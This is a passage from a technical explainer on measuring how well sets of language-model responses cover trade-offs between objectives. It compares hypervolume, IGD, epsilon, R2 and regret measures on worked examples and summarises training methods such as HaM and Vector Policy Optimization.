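Alignment researchers sometimes use the base model's performance as the reference point instead. *APEX* (2026) does this for an image generator trained on four objectives: legible text, human preference, freedom from distortion, and aesthetic appeal. It adjusts the objectives' weights during training and compares the result with fixed equal weights and with two models trained for one objective each. It evaluates a single final version of each model, so the hypervolume is just the product of the four improvements over the base model. Recalculating the hypervolume from the paper's scores with a reference point of zero gives very different results.

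| Training method | Reference: base model (× 0.00001) | Reference: zero |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weights | 4.49 | 0.385 |
| Human preference only | 1.11 | 0.312 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.41 | 0.358 |
| Legible text only | 0.00 | 0.343 |

The adaptive method ranks first either way, but its lead over fixed weights shrinks from a factor of eleven to 8%. The preference-only model drops from second place to last. The text-only model raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but its published hypervolume is 0 because it fell slightly below the base model on two objectives, one of them by only 0.01 on a five-point scale (from 4.07 to 4.06).

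The base model is a sensible reference point if any loss on any objective is unacceptable. But a response at one end of a trade-off will often be worse than the base model on the other objective, and it then adds nothing to the hypervolume, which is a disadvantage when measuring coverage. When *APEX* tracks progress over time, it instead uses scores from early in training as the reference point, so its hypervolumes from the two settings are not comparable.

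### Rescaling an objective

Changing the scale of one objective can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge rates harmlessness from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, so a score of s becomes 1 + 4s, while helpfulness still runs from 0 to 1. If the developer keeps (0, 0) as the reference point, the hypervolumes are 2.68 for A, 3.50 for B, 3.87 for C and 3.36 for D. B now ranks above D, although no response has changed, because the lowest possible harmlessness score is now 1 and keeping the reference point at 0 in effect moves it down.

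Multiplying an objective's scores and its reference value by the same number multiplies every hypervolume by that number, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but a curved transformation can change the ranking. For example, replacing harmlessness scores with their square roots gives B a hypervolume of 0.760 and D 0.716 from a reference point of (0, 0). This matters for reward models, whose raw outputs have no natural scale and often go through a curved function before use. Karl and colleagues recommend putting all objectives on a scale from 0 to 1 before comparing sets. Developers should also fix the transformation in advance, because two reasonable choices may produce different winners.

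### The contribution of one response

The marginal contribution of a response is the hypervolume of the set with it minus the hypervolume without it. Each of the two middle responses in B contributes 0.0875, and each end response contributes 0.03. The four contributions add up to only 0.235, because most of B's area lies under more than one response.

The end responses contribute least, although they make B wide. A developer who dropped the response with the smallest contribution would therefore start with one of them. With a reference point of (−1, −1), each end response would contribute 0.18 and the middle ones would still contribute 0.0875, so the developer would drop a middle response first.

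A response's contribution also depends on what else is in the set. C's answer contributes 0.1445 when added to B, but each copy contributes 0 in C because the other three cover the same area. Adding C's answer to B also reduces the contributions of the two middle responses to 0. A response's contribution never increases as the set grows. Developers can use this property to choose a small set from a large pool by repeatedly adding the response with the largest contribution.

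That shortcut doesn't always find the best set. Korogi and Tanabe (2025), in *Analyzing the Landscape of the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem*, note that choosing the best subset is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is rarely a problem for candidate sets. A computer can check all 1,820 ways to choose four responses from sixteen.

### The cost of more objectives

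Sorting the responses takes most of the time when there are two objectives, but with more objectives the boxes overlap in more complicated ways. One exact method adds the volumes of the single boxes, subtracts the overlaps of pairs, adds back the overlaps of triples, and so on. For n responses, this sum has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, which is 65,535 for sixteen responses and more than a quadrillion for fifty.

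Better algorithms exist, and *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one whose running time grows with nᵏ⁻² log n for n points and k objectives. With five objectives, it takes roughly 16,000 basic steps for a candidate set of sixteen, but about 10 billion for a front of 1,000 points. Running time is therefore a concern mainly for large fronts or for calculations repeated throughout training. In those cases, an average over random directions can approximate the exact volume. The R2 indicator is also an average, but over preference weights.

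### Building a reference front

Some measures compare a set with a reference front instead of a reference point. Ideally, this would be the front of all attainable responses. Since that front is unknown, developers usually pool the responses from all the sets they are comparing, then remove duplicates and dominated responses.

Pooling the sixteen responses from the four example sets and removing the dominated ones leaves three distinct reward vectors: (0.95, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.95) from B, and (0.88, 0.85) from C. This pooled front is only the best of what the developer sampled. If A were the only set, its four responses would form the whole front, and A would match it perfectly. Developers also need a separate front for each prompt.

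### Inverted generational distance

Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from each vector on the reference front R to the nearest response in the set S:

IGD(S) = (1/|R|) Σ min d(r, a).

The sum is over the vectors r in R, the minimum is over the responses a in S, and d is the straight-line distance. Lower values are better.

B contains two of the three reference vectors, so their distances are 0. Its nearest response to the third, (0.88, 0.85), is (0.80, 0.55), at a distance of √(0.08² + 0.30²) = 0.310. B's average is therefore 0.103. C contains only (0.88, 0.85), and its distances to the two ends of the front are 0.654 and 0.687, so its average is 0.447. B ranks far ahead of C on IGD, the reverse of the hypervolume ranking at (0, 0).

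This looks like the right result for coverage, but IGD ranks A (0.445) and D (0.386) ahead of C, even though C's answer dominates every response in both sets. IGD is therefore not Pareto compliant. This happens because the straight-line distance counts a surplus as if it were a shortfall. C's answer is 0.07 less helpful than (0.95, 0.20) and 0.65 more harmless, and almost all of the distance between them comes from the extra harmlessness.

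IGD+ corrects this by counting only the objectives on which the response falls short of the reference vector:

d⁺(r, a) = √(Σ max(rᵢ − aᵢ, 0)²).

C's distances to the ends of the front shrink to 0.07 and 0.10, and its average distance shrinks to 0.057. The average is 0.103 for B, 0.131 for D and 0.269 for A. IGD+ is weakly compliant, meaning that a better set never gets a worse value, though the two may tie.

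Both versions depend on which responses enter the pool. Li, Chen and Yao give an example with two sets whose IGD values are 1.41 and 2.12. Adding a third set that resembles the second changes the pooled front, and the values become 1.82 and 1.72, which reverses the order even though neither set has changed. The same could happen to candidate sets if most of the pool came from one sampling method. A developer can limit this risk by fixing the pool before the comparison and thinning out crowded parts of the front.

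### The additive epsilon indicator

The additive epsilon indicator is the smallest amount that a developer would have to add to every score in a set so that each reference vector is matched or beaten by some response:

ε(S) = max over r in R of [min over a in S of (max over i of (rᵢ − aᵢ))].

The worst case for B is the vector (0.88, 0.85). B's closest response, (0.80, 0.55), is 0.30 lower in harmlessness, so B's value is 0.30. C's value is 0.10 because it falls that far short of the harmlessness of (0.20, 0.95). The value is 0.15 for D and 0.38 for A.

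The result is easy to interpret because it is a guarantee in the units of the scores. However, it depends on a single shortfall on one objective, so two sets that differ everywhere else can have the same value. It is also weakly compliant, like IGD+.

### Maximum spread and spacing

Two further measures appear alongside these in optimisation research, although their basic versions need no reference front. Maximum spread is the length of the diagonal of the smallest box that contains all the reward vectors:

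MS(S) = √(Σ (highest score on objective i − lowest score on objective i)²).

The maximum spread is 1.061 for B, 0.849 for D, 0.064 for A and 0 for C. D's high value again reflects differences in quality. Removing dominated responses first leaves only one in D, so D's maximum spread falls to 0.

Spacing measures how evenly the responses lie. Let dᵢ be the L1 distance from response i to its nearest neighbour, and let d̄ be the average of these distances. Then

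SP(S) = √(Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1)).

Lower values mean more even spacing. The spacing is 0, the best possible value, in B, where every response is 0.50 from its nearest neighbour, in D, where nearest neighbours are 0.40 apart, and in C, where nearest neighbours are identical. Only A has a value above 0, at 0.015.

The spacing values Karmakar and colleagues report show how misleading this metric can be. The unsteered model ignores the preference weights, so its seven points differ only by chance, yet its spacing was 0.006. *Rewarded Soups*, whose behaviour did change, had a much worse value of 0.087. *Swiss-Knife* had the best value, 0.002, but Karmakar and colleagues caution that tight spacing can also mean a narrow span. Spacing is informative only when the sets cover a similar range.

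| Measure | Better value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Higher | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.748 | 0.640 |
| IGD | Lower | 0.445 | 0.103 | 0.447 | 0.386 |
| IGD+ | Lower | 0.269 | 0.103 | 0.057 | 0.131 |
| Additive epsilon | Lower | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Maximum spread | Higher | 0.064 | 1.061 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Spacing | Lower | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C ranks first on the three measures that are at least weakly compliant, and B ranks first on IGD and maximum spread. Only IGD+ ranks C first and B second, which is arguably the most sensible order for these sets. But that order depends on the pool happening to include both B's extremes and C's answer.

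The measures also disagree in larger studies. Korogi and Tanabe used seven measures to rank all 2,118,760 ways of choosing five points from fifty, on fronts of several shapes. Most pairs of measures agreed to some degree, but the degree varied widely with the pair and the shape of the front. Tanabe and Ishibuchi searched for the best arrangement of points under each of nine measures. The best arrangement depended on both the measure and the front, and often it was not evenly spread. A developer who optimises one of these measures will get the arrangement that scores best on it, which may not be the one users need.

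### HaM: training several policies for hypervolume

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) introduced *HaM*, the first method to train a set of language-model policies to maximize hypervolume. Most earlier methods need a preference weight during training or use. *HaM* instead trains several policies together without preference weights, so that users can choose among the policies afterwards.

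The method gives each policy a score on each objective. For objective j, this is the average over the dataset of

rⱼ × log p,

where rⱼ is a response's reward on that objective and p is the probability that the policy assigns to the response. Since these scores are negative, *HaM* adds a constant z, divides by z, and replaces anything below 0 with 0. The reference point is then zero, so the choice of z in effect sets the reference point on the original scale.

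Suppose that there are two policies, with scores (u₁, v₁) and (u₂, v₂). Training maximises the area

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − min(u₁, u₂) × min(v₁, v₂).

The first two terms increase as each policy improves, and the last subtracts the overlap between their rectangles. If the two policies were identical, the second rectangle would add nothing to the total, so the objective favours policies that specialise. These scores measure how likely a policy is to reproduce well-rated responses from the dataset, not the quality of the responses it generates.

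Mukherjee and colleagues trained five policies at once. To save memory, the policies share all of one model except the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into next-token probabilities. The base models were OPT-350M and OPT-6.7B, both small and dated by current standards. They compared their method with *Rewards-in-Context* and a baseline that trains a separate model for each of several fixed weights.

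*HaM* used four tasks with different combinations of objectives, such as helpfulness with harmlessness and harmlessness with humour. Each task had three training settings, which gave twelve comparisons with each baseline. The front from *HaM* dominated those of *Rewards-in-Context* and the fixed-weight baseline in eight comparisons each. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it dominated *Rewards-in-Context* only with the smaller model, and no method dominated another once that model received further training on its own responses. Eight policies produced a clearly better front than four.

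Mukherjee and colleagues grouped 200 test prompts into clusters and plotted one point for each policy on each cluster, so some of the spread in these fronts may reflect differences between prompts rather than between policies. But their separate plots for each policy show that the five policies cover different trade-offs, which is better evidence that the method works as intended.

The training calculation is also approximate, since it estimates the hypervolume from a small batch of responses at a time. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a limit on the error, but for five policies, two objectives and their batch size of eight, that limit is about 5.8 at 95% confidence, while the hypervolume itself cannot exceed 1. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

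### Hypervolume-guided reward weighting

Lu and colleagues use marginal contribution to guide the training of a single policy. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with three objectives: accuracy, brevity and clear step-by-step reasoning. A person sets the weights on the objectives, and they stay fixed. After each training step, the method measures the policy's scores on a validation set and calculates how much hypervolume they add to the front of earlier versions. It then multiplies all rewards in the next step by

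0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV),

where ΔHV is the added hypervolume. The multiplier is 0.5 if the new version adds nothing, and 0.65 if it adds 0.1. It can approach 2 only if the gain is very large. Lu and colleagues kept the minimum above 0 because rewards of 0 made responses longer and less accurate.

Lu and colleagues tested the method with GRPO and two simpler reinforcement-learning algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO, each with three settings of the weights. In four of the nine cases, average scores along the front were better on all three objectives than with the same weights and no multiplier. With REINFORCE and weights that favoured accuracy, for example, accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805, average length fell from 837 to 827 tokens, and clarity rose from 0.977 to 0.988. With REINFORCE and equal weights, accuracy and clarity fell. The multiplier was higher in that case, and they suspect that it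 made the updates too aggressive. The method needed slightly fewer steps to reach its front with GRPO and slightly more with the other two algorithms.

The GRPO results are hard to attribute to the multiplier. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward by the same number has almost no effect on the update. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain much of the difference. With REINFORCE, the multiplier changes the size of the update, but the fixed weights still determine the balance between the objectives.

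Unlike the points on the front that *HaM* produces, the points on this front are versions of one policy saved at different times, and a user cannot move between them by requesting a different balance. A larger hypervolume here means that training found better combinations of accuracy, brevity and clarity, which is useful but not the same as steerability.

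## Whether every preference weight finds a good response

Users care how good the best available response is for the balance of objectives they want. A developer can measure this directly by finding the best weighted score in a candidate set at each preference weight and averaging these scores over the weights. Hypervolume instead measures an area in score space, which means little to a user.

### Expected best score

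This average is the expected best score:

EBS(S) = average over w of max over a in S of [w × h + (1 − w) × s].

Here h and s are the helpfulness and harmlessness of response a. Hayes and colleagues call the same quantity the expected utility metric when they apply it to trained policies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes it as closely related to the R2 indicator from optimisation research. *On the Properties of the R2 Indicator* (Brockhoff, Wagner and Trautmann, 2012) defines R2 as the expected utility of the best member of a set, where the utility can be a weighted sum or another function.

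As w rises from 0 to 1, a response's weighted score moves in a straight line from its harmlessness score to its helpfulness score. At each w, the best score in the set is the value of the highest line. If all weights are equally common, the calculation for set B is as follows.

| Range of w | Best response | Share of weights | Average score in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | (0.20, 0.95) | 0.3 | 0.8375 |
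| 0.3 to 0.5 | (0.55, 0.80) | 0.2 | 0.7000 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | (0.80, 0.55) | 0.2 | 0.7000 |
| 0.7 to 1 | (0.95, 0.20) | 0.3 | 0.8375 |

Multiplying each average by its share and adding the results gives 0.783 for B, compared with 0.684 for A, 0.865 for C and 0.800 for D. Hypervolume with a reference point of (0, 0) ranks them in the same order. D's best response scores 0.80 at every weight. B's best response scores higher than that below w = 0.2 and above w = 0.8, but only 0.675 at w = 0.5.

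The weighted-sum version needs a distribution of weights but no reference point. According to *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023), researchers originally chose a uniform distribution mostly for convenience. The choice of distribution can change the ranking. If half the users cared only about helpfulness and the other half only about harmlessness, B would score 0.95 and C would still score 0.865. If every user's weight lay between 0.4 and 0.6, B would score 0.688, barely ahead of A at 0.676. A developer who knows roughly what users want should therefore base the distribution on that.

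Stretching one objective's scale has much the same effect as giving it more weight. With harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 5, B scores 2.60 and D 2.50, so B overtakes D. Adding a constant to one objective doesn't affect the ranking, because it raises every set's score by the same amount.

Many implementations average over a short list of weights instead of the whole range, which can also change the order. B scores 0.858 and beats D with only the weights 0, 0.5 and 1, but scores 0.798 and falls just behind D with eleven evenly spaced weights. Short lists favour B because they count the two extreme weights too heavily. With two objectives, developers can calculate the exact average from the points where the lines cross. With more objectives, they can average over a large random sample of weights.

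### Supported responses

The third response in set A, (0.79, 0.56), lies exactly halfway between the second and the fourth. It ties with them at w = 0.5 and scores lower than one of them at every other weight. No response dominates it, so it is on A's front, but deleting it would not change the expected best score.

A response is supported if it is the only best choice for some range of weights. Every supported response is on the front, but some responses on the front are unsupported. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, where they train a language model to maximise the expected best score, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) give the example of an unsupported response at (0.49, 0.49) alongside others at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The balanced response scores 0.49 under every weighting, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5.

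A weighted sum can miss a response that some users would prefer. Suppose a set contains B's reckless response at (0.95, 0.20), its timid one at (0.20, 0.95), and a balanced one at (0.55, 0.55). At w = 0.5, both extreme responses score 0.575 and the balanced one scores 0.55. At any other weight, one of the extremes scores even higher and the balanced one still scores 0.55, so the weighted sum never selects it. In one sense this is correct, because giving each extreme response to half the users would average 0.575 on both objectives. But each user receives only one response, and someone who wants a reasonably helpful and reasonably safe answer may dislike both extremes.

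The usual alternative is the Tchebycheff function, which looks only at the larger weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With an ideal of (1, 1), the cost of a response is

max[w × (1 − h), (1 − w) × (1 − s)].

Lower values are better. At w = 0.5, the function's value is 0.225 for the balanced response and 0.40 for each extreme one, so the balanced response is best. With the right weight, this function can select any point on the front.

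*Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator: Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration* (Schäpermeier and Kerschke, 2024) gives an exact method for averaging the lowest Tchebycheff value over all weights when there are two objectives. The method sorts the non-dominated responses and finds the weights at which the best response changes. It then splits each response's range of weights at the point where the larger weighted shortfall switches from one objective to the other. Within each piece, the Tchebycheff value is linear in the weight, so the average is easy to calculate. Sorting takes most of the running time.

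With an ideal of (1, 1), this method gives 0.242 for A, 0.137 for B, 0.102 for C and 0.150 for D, so B now ranks ahead of D. From about w = 0.7 to w = 0.8, B's second response gets the same value as D's best one. Both have a helpfulness of 0.80, and their difference in harmlessness, which the weighted sum counts in full, does not affect the larger shortfall.

Schäpermeier and Kerschke also prove that their exact version is strictly Pareto compliant. Researchers had previously proved this only for hypervolume and measures based on it. Averaging over a finite list of weights loses this property, because an improvement may affect only weights missing from the list. In their test, about 1,000 weights gave a good approximation. The weighted-sum version is only weakly compliant even when it uses every weight, because adding an unsupported response to the front does not change it.

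R2 and hypervolume often agree. Brockhoff and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.76 between them on a large number of random sets. The Tchebycheff version of R2 needs an ideal point, whereas hypervolume needs a deliberately poor one. An ideal point is often easier to choose because many scoring scales have an obvious maximum.

The weighted sum is the natural choice when the training method also combines objectives with a weighted sum, because it then measures what the method can use. The Tchebycheff version is better when a serious weakness on one objective makes a response unacceptable, however strong it is on the other.

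### The effective number of winning responses

Another way to use the winning ranges is to count how many responses are useful to someone. A simple count treats a response that wins at half of all weights the same as one that wins at 1%. A better measure takes the shares of weights that the responses win, p₁, p₂ and so on, and calculates

N = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The negated sum is the entropy of the shares. N equals n when n responses win equal shares, and is close to 1 when one response wins at almost every weight. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) applies this formula to trained policies and calls the result effective coverage.

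The shares in B are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so N is 3.92, close to the maximum of 4. For D, N is 1 because its best response wins at every weight. N is also 1 for C if identical responses count as one.

But A has a value of 2.57. Its responses are almost identical, yet their winning shares are 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0.5. The formula depends on which response wins, not on the margin, so it has the same weakness as the conflict rate. A reader could wrongly conclude that A offers about two-thirds of B's variety.

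The expected best score minus the average score of the best single response shows whether the winners differ enough to matter. In A, the best single response averages 0.675 across the weights, and choosing the best response at each weight raises the average only to 0.684, a gain of 0.009. In B, the best single response also averages 0.675, but choosing at each weight raises the average to 0.783, a gain of 0.108. The gain is 0 in C and D.

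Like the conflict rate and the mean pairwise distance, the effective number can fall when a set improves. Adding C's answer to B raises the expected best score from 0.783 to 0.875 but lowers the effective number from 3.92 to 1.99. The effective number falls because the new answer scores highest at 77% of weights, and the two middle responses no longer score highest at any.

### When one answer makes a dial unnecessary

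Suppose a developer is deciding whether to give users a dial that sets the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The dial would be useful with the responses in B, because the best response changes three times as the dial moves from one end to the other, but it would do nothing with C's single answer. Yet C's answer scores higher than anything in B for every weight from about 0.13 to 0.90, so most users would be better off with C and no dial than with B and a dial that always picked the best response.

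The remaining users lose something, and the largest shortfall measures how much. It is the greatest difference, over all weights, between the best score available anywhere and the best score in the set:

Shortfall(S) = max over w of [best score in the pool at w − best score in S at w].

Hayes and colleagues call this maximal utility loss. They suggest pooling the sets being compared, as one would to build a reference front. Here, that gives sixteen responses.

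B's largest shortfall is 0.19, at w = 0.5, where C's answer scores 0.865 and B's best score is 0.675. C's largest shortfall is 0.10, at w = 0, where the timid response scores 0.95 and C's answer scores 0.85. D falls short by 0.15 at both ends of the range. A falls short by 0.38 at w = 0, because none of its responses is especially safe.

These values match the additive epsilon indicator for A, C and D but not for B, whose epsilon value is 0.30. At w = 0.5, B's second response is 0.08 less helpful and 0.30 less harmless than C's answer. The epsilon indicator uses only the larger of these differences, while the weighted score averages them.

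The weight at which the largest shortfall occurs suggests that B needs a better balanced answer and A needs a safer one, which can help a developer choose the next steering prompt.

Database researchers study a closely related problem. Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (*Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets*, 2017) look for a small subset of a large database that contains a nearly best item for every user, whatever weights the user puts on the items' attributes. They measure regret as a ratio of scores instead of a difference. Known algorithms solve the problem in polynomial time for two attributes, but it is NP-complete for three or more. In the pool of sixteen responses, C's answer alone limits the largest shortfall to 0.10. Adding the timid response reduces it to 0.07, and adding the reckless one as well reduces it to 0.

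*Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018) objects that a worst-case measure can make a selection look bad because of one improbable set of weights, even if the selection suits nearly everyone, and proposes minimising average regret instead. The average shortfall from the pool is 0.191 for A, 0.092 for B, 0.010 for C and 0.075 for D. B and D swap places when the average is taken over only the extreme weights, as they did for the expected best score, so the average still depends on how common each weight is among users. The largest shortfall requires no assumption about this, which makes it a useful second check.

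A third option is to count the weights at which a set does badly. Bonin and colleagues define abandoned preference mass as the share of weights at which a policy's score is less than 90% of a baseline's. The last row of this table shows that share with the pooled responses as the baseline.

| Measure | Better value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | Higher | 0.684 | 0.783 | 0.865 | 0.800 |
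| R2 with Tchebycheff costs | Lower | 0.242 | 0.137 | 0.102 | 0.150 |
| Effective number of winners | Higher | 2.57 | 3.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain over the best single response | Higher | 0.009 | 0.108 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest shortfall | Lower | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Abandoned preference mass | Lower | 99% | 54% | 1% | 16% |

C is best on all four measures that account for response quality at each weight, but worst or tied for worst on the two that reward having different winners. C is the better set for a user who needs an answer now, while B is better for a developer who wants annotators' choices to show how their priorities differ. For many prompts, an answer as good as C's may not exist, and the only way to serve users with different priorities is then to offer responses that change with the weight.

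### Abandoned preference mass in reinforcement learning

Bonin and colleagues compared a count of winners with a measure of quality in experiments on simulated robots. One robot, for example, has to hop forward while limiting its energy use. A single policy controls each robot and receives a preference weight as part of its input, so an operator can request a different balance between objectives.

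Hindsight relabelling is a way to get more use out of old training data. If a robot is asked for a particular balance of speed and economy but falls over after a few steps, relabelling replaces the requested balance with the one the robot achieved. If the robot keeps failing in the same way, the relabelled data will contain only a narrow range of preferences.

The experiments covered four algorithms in nine environments, which gave 36 settings, most with 16 training runs per condition. The main outcome was the final policy's weighted score, averaged over preference weights. Relabelling made the final policy worse in 19 settings and better in one, with no clear effect in the other 16. The effect size was the difference from ordinary training divided by the standard deviation across runs.

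Across the 32 settings with usable fronts, the effective number of winners had a rank correlation of +0.40 with this effect, so policies that offered more distinct trade-offs tended to be harmed less. Abandoned preference mass had a rank correlation of −0.73 with the effect, so policies that had poor responses for more preference weights tended to be harmed more.

Two settings illustrate the difference. In one version of the hopping task, the policy's front stayed varied, but its scores fell so far that it abandoned 100% of the weights, a failure that the effective number did not reflect. This case resembles a poor version of B. In the only setting where relabelling helped, the policy had concentrated on a narrow range of behaviours that were good for nearly every weight, and it abandoned only 10% of the weights, much like the excellent answer in C.

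However, the correlations do not show that either measure can predict the result of training, because Bonin and colleagues compute both from the final policy's scores, not from the training data. Abandoned preference mass and the outcome measure also both compare the relabelled policy with an ordinarily trained one on the same weights, so a strong correlation between them partly comes from how they are defined. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge that abandoned preference mass redescribes the damage in terms of coverage and does not independently explain it.

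Their experiments on the training data are better evidence of a cause. For one algorithm on the hopping task, they varied how much of the data they relabelled. The policy did no worse than usual when they relabelled 25% or 50%. At 75% the effect was −0.49 standard deviations, and at 100% it was −3.48. Keeping some of the original requests therefore prevented most of the damage.

They also tried replacing each requested preference with a mixture of 75% of the request and 25% of the achieved balance. This repaired 16 of the 19 harmed settings and reduced the average abandoned preference mass in the harmed settings from 69% to 6%. Filtering out the relabelled examples that the model fitted worst was less effective in the settings where they tried it. These results suggest that a policy needs to train on a wide range of requested preferences. They provide little evidence about how varied the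 candidate responses to one prompt should be, because robots have no candidate sets and the experiments changed the requests rather than the available behaviour.

### Vector Policy Optimization

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues turn the expected best score into a training reward for language models. Their method, *Vector Policy Optimization* (*VPO*), prompts the model to write three answers in sequence, so that it can deliberately make each one different from the earlier ones. It scores every answer on each objective, draws 100 random sets of weights, finds the best weighted score among the three answers for each set, and averages these best scores. GRPO then uses this average as the reward for the whole sequence.

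A response that does badly under equal weights can raise the reward if it is the best under other weights. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if the model writes enough responses, every set with the maximum reward includes all the supported responses. Unsupported responses are never needed to reach that maximum. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a set.

*VPO* trains a model to produce varied attempts so that a later search can pick the best one, usually under a single fixed set of weights. It does not aim to make the trade-off adjustable. Its main evaluation samples 30 answers per question and calculates the expected score of the best answer among a random few of them. It also reports diversity, measured as the mean pairwise L1 distance between the answers' reward vectors.

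The four main tasks have four or five objectives each. In *MuSiQue*, the model answers a question that requires several documents, and it earns separate scores for citing each document and for the final answer. In the maze task, it plans a route to reach the exit, collect gold and diamonds, and avoid lava, but any route that visits both the gold and the diamond corners is too long. In *EUREQA*, it must identify five hidden names in a chain of clues. *ToolRL* tests whether the model calls software tools with the right format, names and arguments.

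The table compares *VPO* with ordinary GRPO and two other methods. Max@k training rewards the best of several separate answers under fixed weights. Multi-RLVR also makes the model write three answers in sequence, but rewards all of them under the same fixed weights.

| Training | MuSiQue, best of 3 | MuSiQue, best of 30 | MuSiQue diversity | Maze, best of 3 | Maze, best of 30 | Maze diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
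| None, one answer at a time | 0.310 | 0.423 | 0.634 | 0.341 | 0.714 | 0.905 |
| None, three in sequence | 0.402 | 0.506 | 0.855 | 0.066 | 0.334 | 0.176 |
| GRPO | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.054 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.003 |
| Max@k | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.175 | 0.526 | 0.577 | 0.671 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.814 | 0.420 | 0.436 | 0.187 |
| *VPO* | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.587 | 0.512 | 0.593 | 1.006 |

GRPO gives almost the same result every time, so sampling 30 answers instead of 3 barely helps. *VPO* has the highest best-of-30 score of any trained model on both tasks, but Max@k does slightly better with three answers.

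High diversity does not guarantee good answers. On *MuSiQue*, the untrained model has the most diverse reward vectors when it writes three answers in sequence, but its best-of-30 score is only 0.506. Many of its answers score zero on every objective, and these are far from its better answers, which raises the measured diversity, as in set D. When the untrained model wrote one answer at a time, a pool of 30 answers contained an average of 4.04 distinct reward vectors, but only 0.88 of them reached half the maximum score. *VPO* averaged 3.33 distinct vectors, of which 2.44 reached that level, and GRPO averaged 1.33, of which 1.09 did.

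The maze results are less favourable to training. The untrained model's best-of-30 score is 0.714, well above *VPO*'s 0.593, and the two are about equal with 10 answers. *VPO* makes a small batch much better, but the untrained model can find better routes given enough attempts. A developer who can sample many responses and discard most of them might therefore do better on such a task without this training.

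On EUREQA, VPO had a best-of-30 score of 0.279, compared with 0.267 for Multi-RLVR and 0.236 for GRPO. On ToolRL, VPO's responses were about ten times as diverse as Max@k's but scored no higher (0.952 compared with 0.954).

These comparisons use fixed weights, so they don't measure how well the answers serve different preferences. In a separate comparison on *MuSiQue*, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also report the expected best score among three answers when the weights are drawn at random. *VPO* scored 0.856 and GRPO 0.830. When they gave the other methods three times as many training samples, GRPO reached 0.841, and a variant that normalises each objective separately reached 0.850. *VPO* still led narrowly, but each figure comes from a single training run.

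In another comparison on *MuSiQue*, *VPO* scored lower than GRPO when the user received only one answer, averaging about 0.66 compared with about 0.735. Sampling GRPO at a higher temperature did not provide the same variety as *VPO*. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 improved GRPO's best-of-30 score from 0.767 to 0.788, while *VPO* scored 0.847 at 0.7.

### A policy that ignored its weights

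Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also trained a model to take preference weights as input. They wrote the weights into the maze prompt, for example by asking for more gold or less lava, and rewarded the model according to them. At test time, they supplied either equal or random weights.

When routes were scored with equal weights, the best of three averaged 0.205 in both cases, as did the best of six. The model had learned to produce one kind of route regardless of the request. It also scored less than half as high as ordinary GRPO, so the training had failed more generally.

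This is one run on one task, and the training data may have contributed to the failure. Each of the 1,000 training mazes kept the same set of weights throughout training, so the model was never trained on how the right route through a given maze changes with the weights. Still, the result shows that writing weights into the prompt is not enough to make a policy steerable, even on a task with a built-in trade-off.

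### Little gain when the objectives agree

*VPO* brought no such benefit on *UltraFeedback* prompts, where a reward model scored each response on the dataset's four qualities and on overall quality. The evaluation used only the overall score. The best of 50 responses scored 0.776 with *VPO* and 0.779 with GRPO. A single response scored 0.700 with *VPO*, the same as with the untrained model, and 0.741 with GRPO.

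Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute this to nearly collinear objectives, whose scores rise and fall almost together. The average correlation between objectives was 0.95 for responses from *VPO* and 0.82 for those from GRPO. If one response is best on every objective, it scores highest at every weight, so the expected best score no longer rewards variety. On the maze, *MuSiQue* and *EUREQA*, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.39, and *VPO* did better than GRPO on all three.

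*ToolRL* is a partial exception, because *VPO* still had a small advantage over GRPO there even though the correlation for *VPO* was 0.86. With five tasks, the pattern is only suggestive. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also calculated the correlations from responses produced after training, and they pooled responses to different prompts. To judge whether this kind of training is worthwhile, a developer would need correlations measured within candidate sets before training.

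## Embedding diversity and what it misses

Embedding diversity measures how far apart the responses in a candidate set lie in an embedding space. Unlike all the measures so far, it needs only the text of the responses and no scores on the objectives, so developers can calculate it for any prompt with little compute. But embedding models are not trained on the objectives, so a large distance between two embeddings does not imply a large distance between the reward vectors.

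### How a response becomes an embedding

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It splits the text into tokens, computes a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it, and usually averages these vectors into one. Developers train the model on pairs of related texts, such as paraphrases, until related texts get similar vectors. Several of the studies below use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that outputs vectors of 384 numbers.

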